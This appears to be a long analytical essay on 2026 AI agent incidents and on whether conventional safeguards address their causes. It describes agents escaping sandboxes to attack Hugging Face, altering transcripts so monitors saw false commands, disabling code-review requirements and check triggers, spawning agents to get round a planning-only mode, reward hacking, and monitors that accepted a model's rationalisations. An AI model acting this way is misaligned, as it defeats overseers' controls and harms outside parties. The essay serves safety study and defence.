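Much of what went wrong is classical. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, which gave many agents a reason to look for something else. The software service the agents shared was not designed to keep its users apart. Someone had left working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in some situations.

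*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review based on the companies' first disclosures, observes that the same escalation can be described as a failure of the agent's objective or as a technical path through the system. It treats the test environment as part of the security boundary. On this view, OpenAI's most important mistake was putting capable agents into an environment with ways out.

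These faults explain how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why agents that recognised a limit went past it, or why they divided up the work and kept trying new approaches for days. By the three-question test, the agents had the relevant information, acted anyway and rerouted, looking for alternatives when Hugging Face's automated checks rejected some of their requests.

Anderson and Needham's own evidence suggests that the two readings are compatible. They cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which most security failures came from people opportunistically exploiting design and management blunders. The people who exploited those blunders were still thieves, and OpenAI's mistakes likewise do not make the attack an accident.

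An earlier repair is a partial test. Agents gained administrator access to the shared software service on 26 June and were using it to leave each other messages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, worked on the weakness that had given them administrator access, and on 6 July switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages. It restarted its experiments the next day. By the evening of 8 July, new agents had set up two new message boards.

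The new agents had started without the old messages and found the possibility again for themselves, so this was not rerouting by the original agents. Because OpenAI had left the impossible tasks and the shared service in place, the recurrence of the behaviour fits the classical reading as well as the goal-directed one. It does show that closing one route and clearing away the results was not enough while many agents still had the same reason to search.

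Other safeguards worked. On 13 July Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access. Some noticed that their credentials no longer worked, and at least two decided to wait for the service to recover. That day, agents on the board also returned to OpenAI's own software service and obtained administrator credentials again. Many of the leading agents had already stopped early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, so nobody knows how the full group would have responded to losing access.

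The evidence has other weaknesses. To read the transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the attackers look more reasonable or better coordinated than they were. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions with the investigators and could remove confidential details, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without noting the removal.

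Most importantly for the question of causes, they could not rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Anthropic's replays had shown that its research model would stop if the instructions let it end a broken exercise without penalty. Nobody has done the equivalent test for the Hugging Face attack. A sentence allowing agents to report an impossible task might have kept most of them away from the message board.

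### AISI's 122 runs

Less than two weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes AI agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. Willison (2026), quoting the accompanying technical paper, dates the activity to 25–28 July and gives a total of 122 attempts at two challenges.

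According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the runs involved seven models, and AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. That is about 8% of the runs. AISI found no such actions in the rest, even though they had an open internet connection. Of the 19 actions, 17 occurred in runs of Claude Mythos 5. This suggests that the tendency to search varies a good deal between models, although a fair comparison would also need the number of runs for each model.

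The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone. In one, an agent tried to get its code accepted into a real software project, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI called the sequence its clearest example so far of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without a specific instruction to do so. Human code review is a conventional safeguard that mostly catches honest mistakes. Here it also stopped an agent that may have been trying to mislead the reviewer. But a single rejection is weak evidence of how reviewers would handle many such attempts, or more skilful ones.

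AISI's case also has a strong classical side. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that the institute identified five possible contributing factors, including that it had switched off some of the models' cybersecurity safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access, and not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do there. Without a clear prohibition, the agents had less information about their limits, so the first of the three questions is harder to answer for them than for the agents at OpenAI that wrote down that they were out of scope.

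AISI noticed the problem because its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, and it ended the tests. Nothing in the environment kept the agents off the live internet, but their repeated activity there was visible, which illustrates the point about failed attempts.

### Another route after a new control

Huang and colleagues report that agents in training at DeepSeek searched their sandboxes for leftover answers to their tasks, including in files and internal channels that belonged to the platform. DeepSeek then restricted which files the agents could read and change and which internal connections they could use. An agent responded by trying a different route to the protected files. The attempt damaged the file system's own records and forced the file system to shut down.

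This is close to a direct observation of rerouting. When Wang and colleagues tested how defences coped with varied actions, they chose the new form of the harmful action themselves, whereas at DeepSeek the agent chose it. The result also shows that a search can do harm even if it doesn't reach its target. The shutdown came from an attempt to get past a control, so a count of successful breaches would miss it.

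The same report describes failures with no sign of a search. One agent's text search across the whole system triggered a bug that crashed the operating system's core. Another was supposed to send attack commands to a separate virtual machine but ran them in its own container, causing a similar crash. A third started a command that prints without end, and the platform stored tens of gigabytes of its output. Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to ordinary commands and mistakes, not to any deliberate attempt to cause damage.

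The two kinds of failure need different fixes. A limit on stored output would deal with the endless printing, because that agent had no reason to look for another way to fill the disk. The new file controls applied to an agent that was still seeking the answers, so DeepSeek had to consider what the agent would try next. Deleting the leftover answers would remove its reason to look for a way around the controls, and the company does clear such material from agent-built environments before reusing them.

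DeepSeek does not claim to have solved either problem. Huang and colleagues write that the access controls are only a partial solution and not a general defence against destructive behaviour, and that the company keeps strengthening the system as models change. They describe the rerouting in a few sentences, without a transcript or a replay, and give no counts of either kind of failure. Their account shows that searches and slips occur on the same platform, but not how often an agent that meets a new control looks for a way around it.

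## What the incident record leaves out

DeepSeek publicly disclosed an attempt to get past its controls, but when a sandbox holds or an interlock blocks a command, the only trace is usually a line in a private log. Someone who loses a live database, by contrast, may post about it the same day. Public collections of agent failures are therefore *censored records*, meaning that some events are missing because of how reports get made.

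This affects step 1 of the argument, the claim that conventional safeguards stop, or would have stopped, the recorded mishaps. If most of those mishaps happened where no safeguard was in place, a basic safeguard would have prevented most of them, almost regardless of why the agents failed.

Two reports from the summer of 2026 show what such entries look like. Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for local testing. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly ran the project's tests, then a cleanup command that emptied the users table in his production database, because the address listed for the test database pointed to the live one. In the other report, an agent got a folder's path wrong and deleted much of the user's home directory before the user stopped it. A separate test database would have prevented the first loss, and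 a sandbox would have prevented the second. Both cases look like slips, but the same safeguards would have worked just as well if the agents had known what they were deleting.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that agents make 1,000 harmful attempts in a year, 900 accidental and 100 goal-directed. Half of each kind happen in deployments with safeguards, which stop 98% of the accidental attempts and 60% of the goal-directed ones. Every successful attempt becomes public, and no stopped attempt does.

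The unprotected deployments contribute 450 accidents and 50 goal-directed failures to the record. In the protected deployments, 9 accidents and 20 goal-directed failures get through. Goal-directed failures therefore make up 70 of the record's 529 entries, or 13%.

Suppose a reviewer correctly identifies which of the 500 entries from unprotected deployments the safeguards would have stopped. They would have stopped 441 of the accidents and 30 of the goal-directed failures, or 94% of the entries. This is not strong support for the classical reading, because the figure would be high for any mix of causes. It would be 98% if every entry were an accident, 79% if half were, and 60% if none were.

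For a single entry, the likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, so learning that a safeguard would have stopped the failure raises the probability that it was an accident from 90% to only about 94%.

The mix of failures is very different in the 29 entries where something got past a safeguard. Of these, 20 (69%) are goal-directed failures. But the 29 entries make up only about 5% of the record, so they have little effect on an average over the whole collection.

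The mix also changes as more companies install safeguards, even if the agents stay the same:

| Share of deployments with safeguards | Accidents recorded | Goal-directed failures recorded | Goal-directed share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 459 | 70 | 13% |
| 90% | 106 | 46 | 30% |
| 100% | 18 | 40 | 69% |

Someone who saw only the incident record would see incidents fall by 94%, which is a real benefit. They would also see the goal-directed share rise from 10% to 69%, and might wrongly conclude that agents had become more devious. The opposite mistake is to see mostly accidents in a record from a time of few safeguards and expect the same of the failures that remain once safeguards are everywhere. Step 5 of the argument rests on this mistake if it is based on today's incident reports.

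The 69% figure depends heavily on the assumed gap between 98% and 60%. If safeguards stopped 95% of goal-directed attempts instead of 60%, only two or three would get through alongside the 9 accidents, and the goal-directed share of the breaches would fall to about 22%. The example also assumes that cautious and careless companies give their agents similar work, but a company with good safeguards may trust its agents with harder or riskier jobs.

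### What the Agent Incident Registry records about safeguards

The real record has too little information to repeat this calculation. Kumar and colleagues built their registry of agent incidents by searching 17 kinds of source, from vulnerability advisories to court records, for events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record needed a source they could open and a supporting quotation.

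In 390 of the 487 records (80%), the source does not give the outcome of any control. Kumar and colleagues treat these outcomes as missing information, not as evidence that there was no safeguard, and leave control outcomes out of their statistics. Each record on the live site, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, is supposed to cover whether a safeguard held, but for most incidents nobody has published that information.

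The registry's main analysis covers 336 records of generative AI systems that acted themselves. Only two records of attacks in real use or failures without an attacker involve agents that need a person's approval for important actions, compared with 33 for fully autonomous agents. The other 23 records of agents that need approval are vulnerabilities and research demonstrations.

Actual harm occurred in 8% of the records of approval-gated agents and 54% of the records of fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues decline to conclude from this that approval works, because they don't know how many agents of each kind were in use and have no matched systems to compare. The two groups also reached the registry by different routes. Most of the records of approval-gated agents are vulnerabilities reported by researchers, usually before anyone has been harmed.

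As a check, Kumar and colleagues recalculated the rates for the full registry as if every group had the same mix of routes. The gap almost disappeared, with 41% for approval-gated agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. But the adjusted figure for approval-gated agents depends on a handful of records, so it doesn't show that approval is useless. There may be so few records because approval prevents many failures that nobody reports, or because few companies use it, and we can't tell which from the registry.

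The choice of sources affects other figures too. A single security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved actual harm. Excluding them raises the share of records with actual harm from 24% to 31%.

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells products for securing agents, and they acknowledge that this gives them a conflict of interest in deciding what to collect and how to label it. The company benefits if readers conclude that failures come from missing safeguards. Their refusal to estimate how well controls work is more credible because it goes against this interest. The labels deserve more caution because one person assigned or settled them all and the second reviewer could see them.

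### How aviation collects near misses

Aviation has a partial remedy for censoring. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System takes voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, including about events that ended safely. If two aircraft come too close and one turns away in time, the crew can report it even though there is no wreckage to investigate. An equivalent system for agents would record some of the 471 stopped attempts in the worked example.

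A reporting system like aviation's would not recover all the missing cases, or recover them in the right proportions. Kumar and colleagues, who cite the aviation system as a precedent for their own method, note NASA's warning that its reports can't be used to establish how often events happen or to provide a stable trend. People still choose what to report, and the reports don't include a count of uneventful flights.

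Voluntary reporting may also work less well for agents, because a user may never learn that an interlock blocked one of the agent's commands, whereas a pilot who has just avoided a collision knows it. The reports would need to come from logs, much as a pattern of blown fuses led Borger to the fault in his Therac-20.

After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked AI companies to track such incidents systematically. The Decoder reported that METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. These changes would help researchers explain incidents as well as count them, since METR's own investigators could not rerun the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

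### Incidents that somebody caught

METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, covers only cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intention. Of the 44 cases, 18 come from METR's tests of AI companies' models. METR had found more than 100 solutions in those tests that it considered cheating, and after a quick review it kept the most interesting. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 from reports that Anthropic publishes with its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the last 2 anonymously.

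In none of the 44 cases did METR find that an agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all 44 if companies applied it. In 5 cases, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but the transcript still showed what it had done.

This is good news about the 44 cases, but it is much less surprising given how they were collected. METR could list only incidents that somebody had noticed, so an agent that erased all evidence of its actions would not appear. The finding is still somewhat informative, because a person could have caught a case by luck that routine monitoring would have missed. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

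Testing the monitors directly gives better evidence of what they might miss. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test in which one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR thought this would be very hard for models at the time, because the monitors would have flagged the researcher's planning notes almost immediately if they could have read them. Those models had to do their hard thinking in writing, where a monitor could see it. Monitoring was therefore a much better safeguard against them than against someone who could plan in private.

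The agents in the Hugging Face attack tampered with the evidence that monitors rely on. Wijk and colleagues explain that small alterations to the agents' transcripts showed one command while a different one ran. A monitor that read only the listed commands would have had a false record in those places.

This doesn't contradict METR's judgement about its 44 cases, but it weakens the reason for extending that judgement to others. Even in this unusually well-documented attack, a small fraction of the agents' activity was missing from the investigators' data.

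### Why striking cases can be too common in the record

The record has distortions other than censoring, and some can make goal-directed failures look more common than they are. METR's catalogue, for example, excludes accidents by design and favours interesting cases, so nobody could use it to estimate how many agent failures are deliberate.

AI companies and government institutes also run tests to find such behaviour and publish the results. Most of the goal-overreach incidents that Wang and colleagues collected came from AI companies' evaluations. The general-purpose AI Incident Database also includes evaluation cases, such as tests at the UK's AI Security Institute and a report that an OpenAI research agent broke into an internal chip-design server. The database lists these cases alongside deletions on people's own computers, though a test may give an agent unusual freedom so that testers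 can see what it does.

The incident record omits runs in which nothing goes wrong. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both published how many runs they examined, but someone who reads the cases one at a time in a database doesn't see those totals.

Reporters prefer interesting stories, and an agent that deceived its owner is more interesting than one that used a wrong file path. But they may also overlook deliberate behaviour when it is technical and does little damage, so press coverage could overstate or understate how common such behaviour is. Some researchers have therefore started from transcripts, the records of what users and agents wrote and did, instead of incident reports.

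### The 698 incidents from social media

For *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British policy institute, searched for transcripts that users had posted on X. It was looking for "scheming", defined as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected about 3.39 million posts made between October 2025 and March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, used a word connected with scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model narrowed these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

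Of these, 516 had the minimum score of 5. This score means that scheming-related behaviour was more plausible than an ordinary error, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor, or the report's credibility was in some doubt. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In a test on 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

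Some of the posts describe agents getting past conventional safeguards. In one, an agent that could not delete files by the usual method found another method that nothing blocked. In another, Gemini was working in a planning-only mode, the kind of restriction Replit promised after the deletion, and reportedly started a second agent with permission to make changes. An agent whose access to the chat service Discord had been revoked reportedly took over another agent's account. If the reports are accurate, these are examples of rerouting and belong to the small class of breaches that the worked example suggests studying first. Most of the evidence is screenshots, which someone could have faked or taken out of context.

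The study has no denominator for an incident rate, because nobody knows how many conversations X users had with agents or how many problems they did not report. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the growth could come from changes in the models, wider use of agents or changes in what people report.

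The study also can't estimate the mix of causes. Its search terms favour posts by people who were alarmed, and its scoring instructions tell the model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors and score them below 5. If the method worked perfectly, it would remove every classical failure. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't, because misunderstanding an instruction and pursuing a different goal can look the same in a transcript. They think limited ability may better explain the more severe harms they found, including database deletions. One user asked Google's Antigravity coding tool to clear a cache, and it deleted the contents of an entire drive, including years of photographs. Nothing in the study's description suggests that the agent was working around an obstacle.

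They also found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their incidents. This suggests that conventional collections miss many cases of apparent scheming, but such collections probably miss even more of the minor slips that nobody thinks worth posting.

News coverage of research can enter the record as an incident. In March, the OECD classified coverage of a study, apparently this one, as an AI incident on the grounds that the harms it described had already occurred (*AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, 2026). A count of entries in the OECD's monitor would therefore include the study as well as any of its cases that had already made the news.

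### Studies of whole coding sessions

A log that starts before anyone knows how a session will end avoids much of this selection. *SWE-chat* (2026) provides such logs from developers who agreed to publish their sessions with coding agents. The dataset now has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 code repositories, including the users' requests, the agents' replies and the commands the agents ran. It includes uneventful sessions, so researchers can calculate rates. The developers are early adopters who opted in, so they may not be typical of people who use coding agents.

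An earlier release of this dataset supplied 5,785 of the 20,574 sessions examined in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The rest came from logs that developers had saved in public repositories with another tool. A language model looked for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did, and a second pass discarded almost half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two human experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

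In about 90% of the episodes, the developer wasted effort or lost trust, but there was no irreversible damage. An incident database would rarely list such episodes. In 38% of the episodes, the agent broke an explicit constraint, and in 10% it went beyond the task on its own initiative. An episode could have more than one label.

These shares don't measure the rate of goal-directed failure. Many of the violations were trivial, such as asking for confirmation after the developer had said not to. The more serious ones included unauthorised changes to cloud systems that put users' data at risk. Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of the violations to a failure to follow instructions, but this mostly restates what happened and doesn't show whether the agent overlooked the instruction or disregarded it.

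They also found that problems became less frequent overall, while broken constraints and false reports of progress made up a larger share of them. The worked example shows how this share can grow without any increase in these two kinds of failure, if other failures become rarer faster.

Even this study has a form of censoring, because it counts only problems that the developer noticed and mentioned in the chat. It omits problems that the developer fixed without mentioning them or that the agent successfully concealed. The method is therefore most likely to miss goal-directed failures that involve concealment.

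A separate analysis, which did not depend on complaints, covered 8,600 sessions from the same public dataset and the researchers' own work. The researchers wrote detailed criteria for two behaviours: giving a false impression of success, and weakening a check on the agent's work without permission. Claude Opus 5 applied the criteria to each transcript. During development, GPT-5.6 Sol argued against the cases marked severe to help refine the criteria. Of the public sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of weakening a check, and 1.8% contained a severe false impression of success.

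The cases include agents that disabled conventional safeguards. One project required another person's review before code could be merged into its main branch. An agent switched off the requirement, merged its code and switched the requirement back on. In another session, an automatic check blocked an agent from making changes itself, and the agent deleted the trigger for the check. Both projects had a basic safeguard in place, so someone who checked only for missing safeguards would have learned little about these failures.

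The 1.9% can't serve as a general rate of goal-directed failure either. A case could count as severe because of its consequences alone. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from a single user's sessions, which had unusually explicit rules about code review. The denominator also includes many sessions with no review or monitoring to weaken. If only half of the sessions had contained a check, the rate among those would have been about 3.8%. To find out how often agents get around safeguards, researchers would have to count the sessions in which an agent encountered one.

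## Whether the cause matters if the safeguard works

A company that has just lost a database can't wait for researchers to find out how often or why agents get around safeguards, but it can block the agent's access to live data the same day. A defender of conventional safeguards can therefore drop step 3, the inference from remedy to cause, and argue that the cause doesn't matter as long as the safeguard works.

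### Protection without a diagnosis

This practical reply is strong. A sandbox works against failures with many different causes, so a company can install one without knowing the cause. For the same reason, the sandbox's success is little evidence for any particular cause. A remedy that worked against only one cause would be better evidence for that cause, but it would protect against fewer failures.

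Doctors can treat a patient before they know exactly what is wrong. If a patient may have bacterial meningitis, the doctor starts a broad antibiotic at once, because the disease can kill before a laboratory identifies the bacterium. But the doctor takes a blood sample first if that causes no delay, since the antibiotic can make the bacterium harder to find. After an agent failure, a company can likewise save the transcript and the environment, and keep access to the model, before it repairs anything.

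Many specialists accept part of this reply. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. They also call AI behaviour that undermines human control a major challenge for safety testing. One can therefore accept step 1, that conventional safeguards would have stopped the recorded mishaps, without accepting step 5, that the failures of more capable agents will be classical too.

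### The case for familiar controls

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the practical case at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think discussions of control focus too much on the extremes of trusting the model's own alignment and having a person approve every action. Requiring approval for every action slows work so much that people either start approving without looking or lose business to less careful competitors.

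Between these extremes, they list many controls from older fields. Safety engineering offers fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which stop it when it crosses a set threshold. Computer security offers least privilege, and the study of how people use computers offers reversible actions. Auditing and monitoring let people step in when needed.

This position does not depend on step 3. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish accidents from misalignment, in which a system does what it was designed or told to do, but the design or command did not match what people intended. They look for the main defence against misalignment outside the model, in better cybersecurity, hardened infrastructure and the checks that institutions already place on important decisions. Evidence that some agent failures are goal-directed therefore doesn't refute their position.

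*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the view more boldly, saying that control without alignment is possible and doesn't seem "particularly hard". It adds that many limits on an AI system's power are and should be external to the system, so that it can't remove them by improving its own design.

In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that control is much more tractable if AI systems don't become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, especially if AI isn't superhumanly persuasive. They expect this condition to hold, partly because defenders can use AI too. They also expect companies to filter out dangerous systems. For example, they think that if a robot stole paperclips because someone wanted them quickly, the company would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

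The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in that filter. The model behind it was a research prototype that OpenAI says it did not intend to release. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that the risks of AI arise mainly in deployment, but this harm reached another company during testing. One could argue that running a model on computers that can reach the internet is already a kind of deployment. On that view, their advice still stands, but AI companies need to apply it in their own research clusters as strictly as a bank would in its payment system.

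Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that agents trained over long periods to maximise a single score would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. OpenAI's agents may not fit that description exactly, but they were both ineffective and dangerous. They never found a general way past the scorer, and they broke into another company's systems while looking for one.

### Installing a safeguard and removing one

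Whether the cause matters depends on the decision. Suppose agent failures cost a company $100,000 a year. A sandbox would prevent 99% of the loss from agents that are unaware of a hazard and 95% of the loss from agents that know about it. The sandbox would also slow work, which would cost $40,000 a year. A warning that names the hazard would cost almost nothing and prevent 90% of the loss from unaware agents, but only 20% of the loss from agents that already know.

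| Protection | Yearly loss if 80% comes from unaware agents | Yearly loss if 80% comes from agents that know |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Sandbox | $1,800 | $4,200 |
| Warning | $24,000 | $66,000 |

A company with no protection should install the sandbox in either case, because it costs $40,000 and reduces losses by more than $95,000. Paying for an investigation first would waste money, since no result could change the decision.

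A year later the company adds the warning and considers removing the sandbox. If most of the loss came from unaware agents, the warning alone leaves a loss of $24,000, which is less than the sandbox costs, so removing it saves money. If most of the loss came from agents that knew, the warning alone leaves a loss of $66,000, and the company should keep the sandbox. The company can't tell which is true from the sandbox's excellent record, because the record would look almost the same in both cases. AECL got a similar decision wrong when it left hardware interlocks out of the Therac-25.

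### Repairing the environment or the training

The cause also matters for deciding what to repair. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors, such as training data and design; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools; and cognitive errors, which arise from the other two. The division helps because different people can fix different causes. A small company like PocketOS can take away an agent's token but can't retrain Claude. If text on a web page tricks an agent into sending out private data, the developer can make the system better at screening what the agent reads, while others can block websites known to carry such text.

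For a developer, the cause matters more. After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs. But it also wrote that containment and monitoring "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place".

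Some of Anthropic's other repairs depend on knowing what caused the failures. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every exercise has a solution, because agents with impossible tasks tend to look for one elsewhere. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions rather than statements of fact. If a model is told "You do not have internet access" and then finds a working connection, it may decide that the internet it has reached must be simulated. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies whatever the model finds. An engineer who knew only that a sandbox would have prevented the incidents would have had no reason to change the wording.

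Other repairs concern *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat the behaviour that scores well. If a task has a loophole, the model can earn a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as loopholes and broken tasks.

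To test whether such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own scoring. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This comparison resembles a matched control, except that it varies the training instead of the environment. It shows that cheating in training can produce such behaviour, though Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause. The results of every action were also simulated by another language model.

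A good sandbox might have completely contained the deliberately trained model, but it would not have removed the tendency the model learned in training. The model would still have that tendency in other environments, which the sandbox would not protect.

Developers can sometimes repair training without a full diagnosis. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning of Claude Mythos 5, the model that published a malicious package, but it found that adding training tasks aimed at alignment reduced such reasoning in a separate test. This result does not prove that a lack of those tasks caused the problem. The improvement was incomplete. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of scope, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

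### Safeguards and more capable agents

Step 5 involves the hardest decision, whether to rely on today's safeguards for a more capable model. A safeguard that an agent would have to get past fails only if the agent tries and succeeds:

P(safeguard holds) = 1 − P(agent tries) × P(agent succeeds, if it tries)

Suppose two sandboxes have each held in 499 of 500 runs, or 99.8% of the time. In the first, only one agent tried to escape, and it succeeded on its first attempt. In the second, all 500 agents tried and one succeeded. If a new model always tries to escape but is no better at it than the old ones, the second sandbox will probably still hold about 99.8% of the time. The first may rarely hold, because its good record came from agents that didn't try to escape.

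A safeguard's success rate therefore carries over to more capable agents only if greater capability doesn't affect how the safeguard works. Withholding a permission is the best candidate for such a safeguard. If the live database accepts no commands from the agent's account, a cleverer command from that account will fail too. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of external limit. But the agent must also be unable to get the permission through other credentials. The agent at PocketOS had a limited credential and found a stronger one in another file.

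A filter that blocks one deletion command fails if the agent thinks of another command with the same effect, and a more capable agent will probably know more such commands. Wang and colleagues found only small differences in harm between current models, but their replications rarely required an agent to look for alternatives.

Sandboxes fall in between. A sandbox is meant to remove access altogether, but it is software and has faults of its own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown weakness in the service they used to install software. A less capable agent might have used that service for years without finding the weakness, and the sandbox would have had no recorded escapes.

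How well monitoring works can also depend on the model's abilities. Anthropic tested new monitors on transcripts of its incidents. Those that reviewed a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed Claude Mythos 5's attack, because they accepted its claim that the systems it reached were not real and that nobody was being harmed. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A model that argues better may be harder to judge from its written reasoning, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

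Companies can measure some of this directly by telling agents to try to get past safeguards. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under test try to escape the sandbox before an evaluation begins, without internet access and under close human supervision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. These tests remove the uncertainty about whether agents will try, and measure how often they succeed. They are much better evidence for step 5 than a year of ordinary use without incidents.

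In these tests, greater capability can also help the defence, since a better model may find a weakness that engineers can then fix. But a result applies only to the models tested, so companies have to repeat the tests with each stronger model. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a model may recognise a test and understate its abilities.

### OpenAI's repairs and the September incident

OpenAI's response to the July attack shows that a company can do a lot to strengthen its safeguards without settling the cause. It first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then allowed this work to resume case by case. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company strengthened its isolation of untrusted code, tightened network restrictions and removed shared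 services that might be vulnerable. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It paused training because of both the attack and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities.

Most of these repairs were conventional safeguards, but the company also expanded its monitoring. Classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If staff are alerted to a likely breach of a critical boundary and can't rule it out within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

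On 20 September a research model in training got out again. It gained limited internet access through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the September breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, according to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Containment failed in both cases, but in September another safeguard limited the consequences, which supports the practical reply.

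The recurrence proves that the July repairs had left at least one way out, but not that the two incidents had the same cause. The July agents were taking a security test and went through a software service, whereas the September model was in training and went through a network setting. A misconfiguration is a classical fault, and a model that tries an ordinary connection and finds it open may not have been looking for a way out. If the model tried one blocked connection after another until it found the gap, the incident looks much more goal-directed. A log of its failed attempts would be better evidence of the cause than the fact that it got out.

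The recurrence also does not show whether escapes had become more or less common, because with better monitoring, OpenAI could detect an incident that it might have missed in June.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded July activity through its new monitoring. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is evidence that the new system would have caught those actions. But the engineers already knew about the attack when they expanded the system, and the agents in a recording can't respond to new controls. The July agents had spent days trying to deceive a transcript check that didn't exist, so they might have acted differently if they had discovered a real one.

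### Safety cases

Nine days after the September incident, OpenAI published guidelines that combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. The guidelines treat the *safety case* as a long-term goal. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used such arguments.

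The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's proposed guidelines, under which developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, test sandboxes with models taken from the training run itself, and keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can rewrite. A live monitoring system should alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it does harm. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

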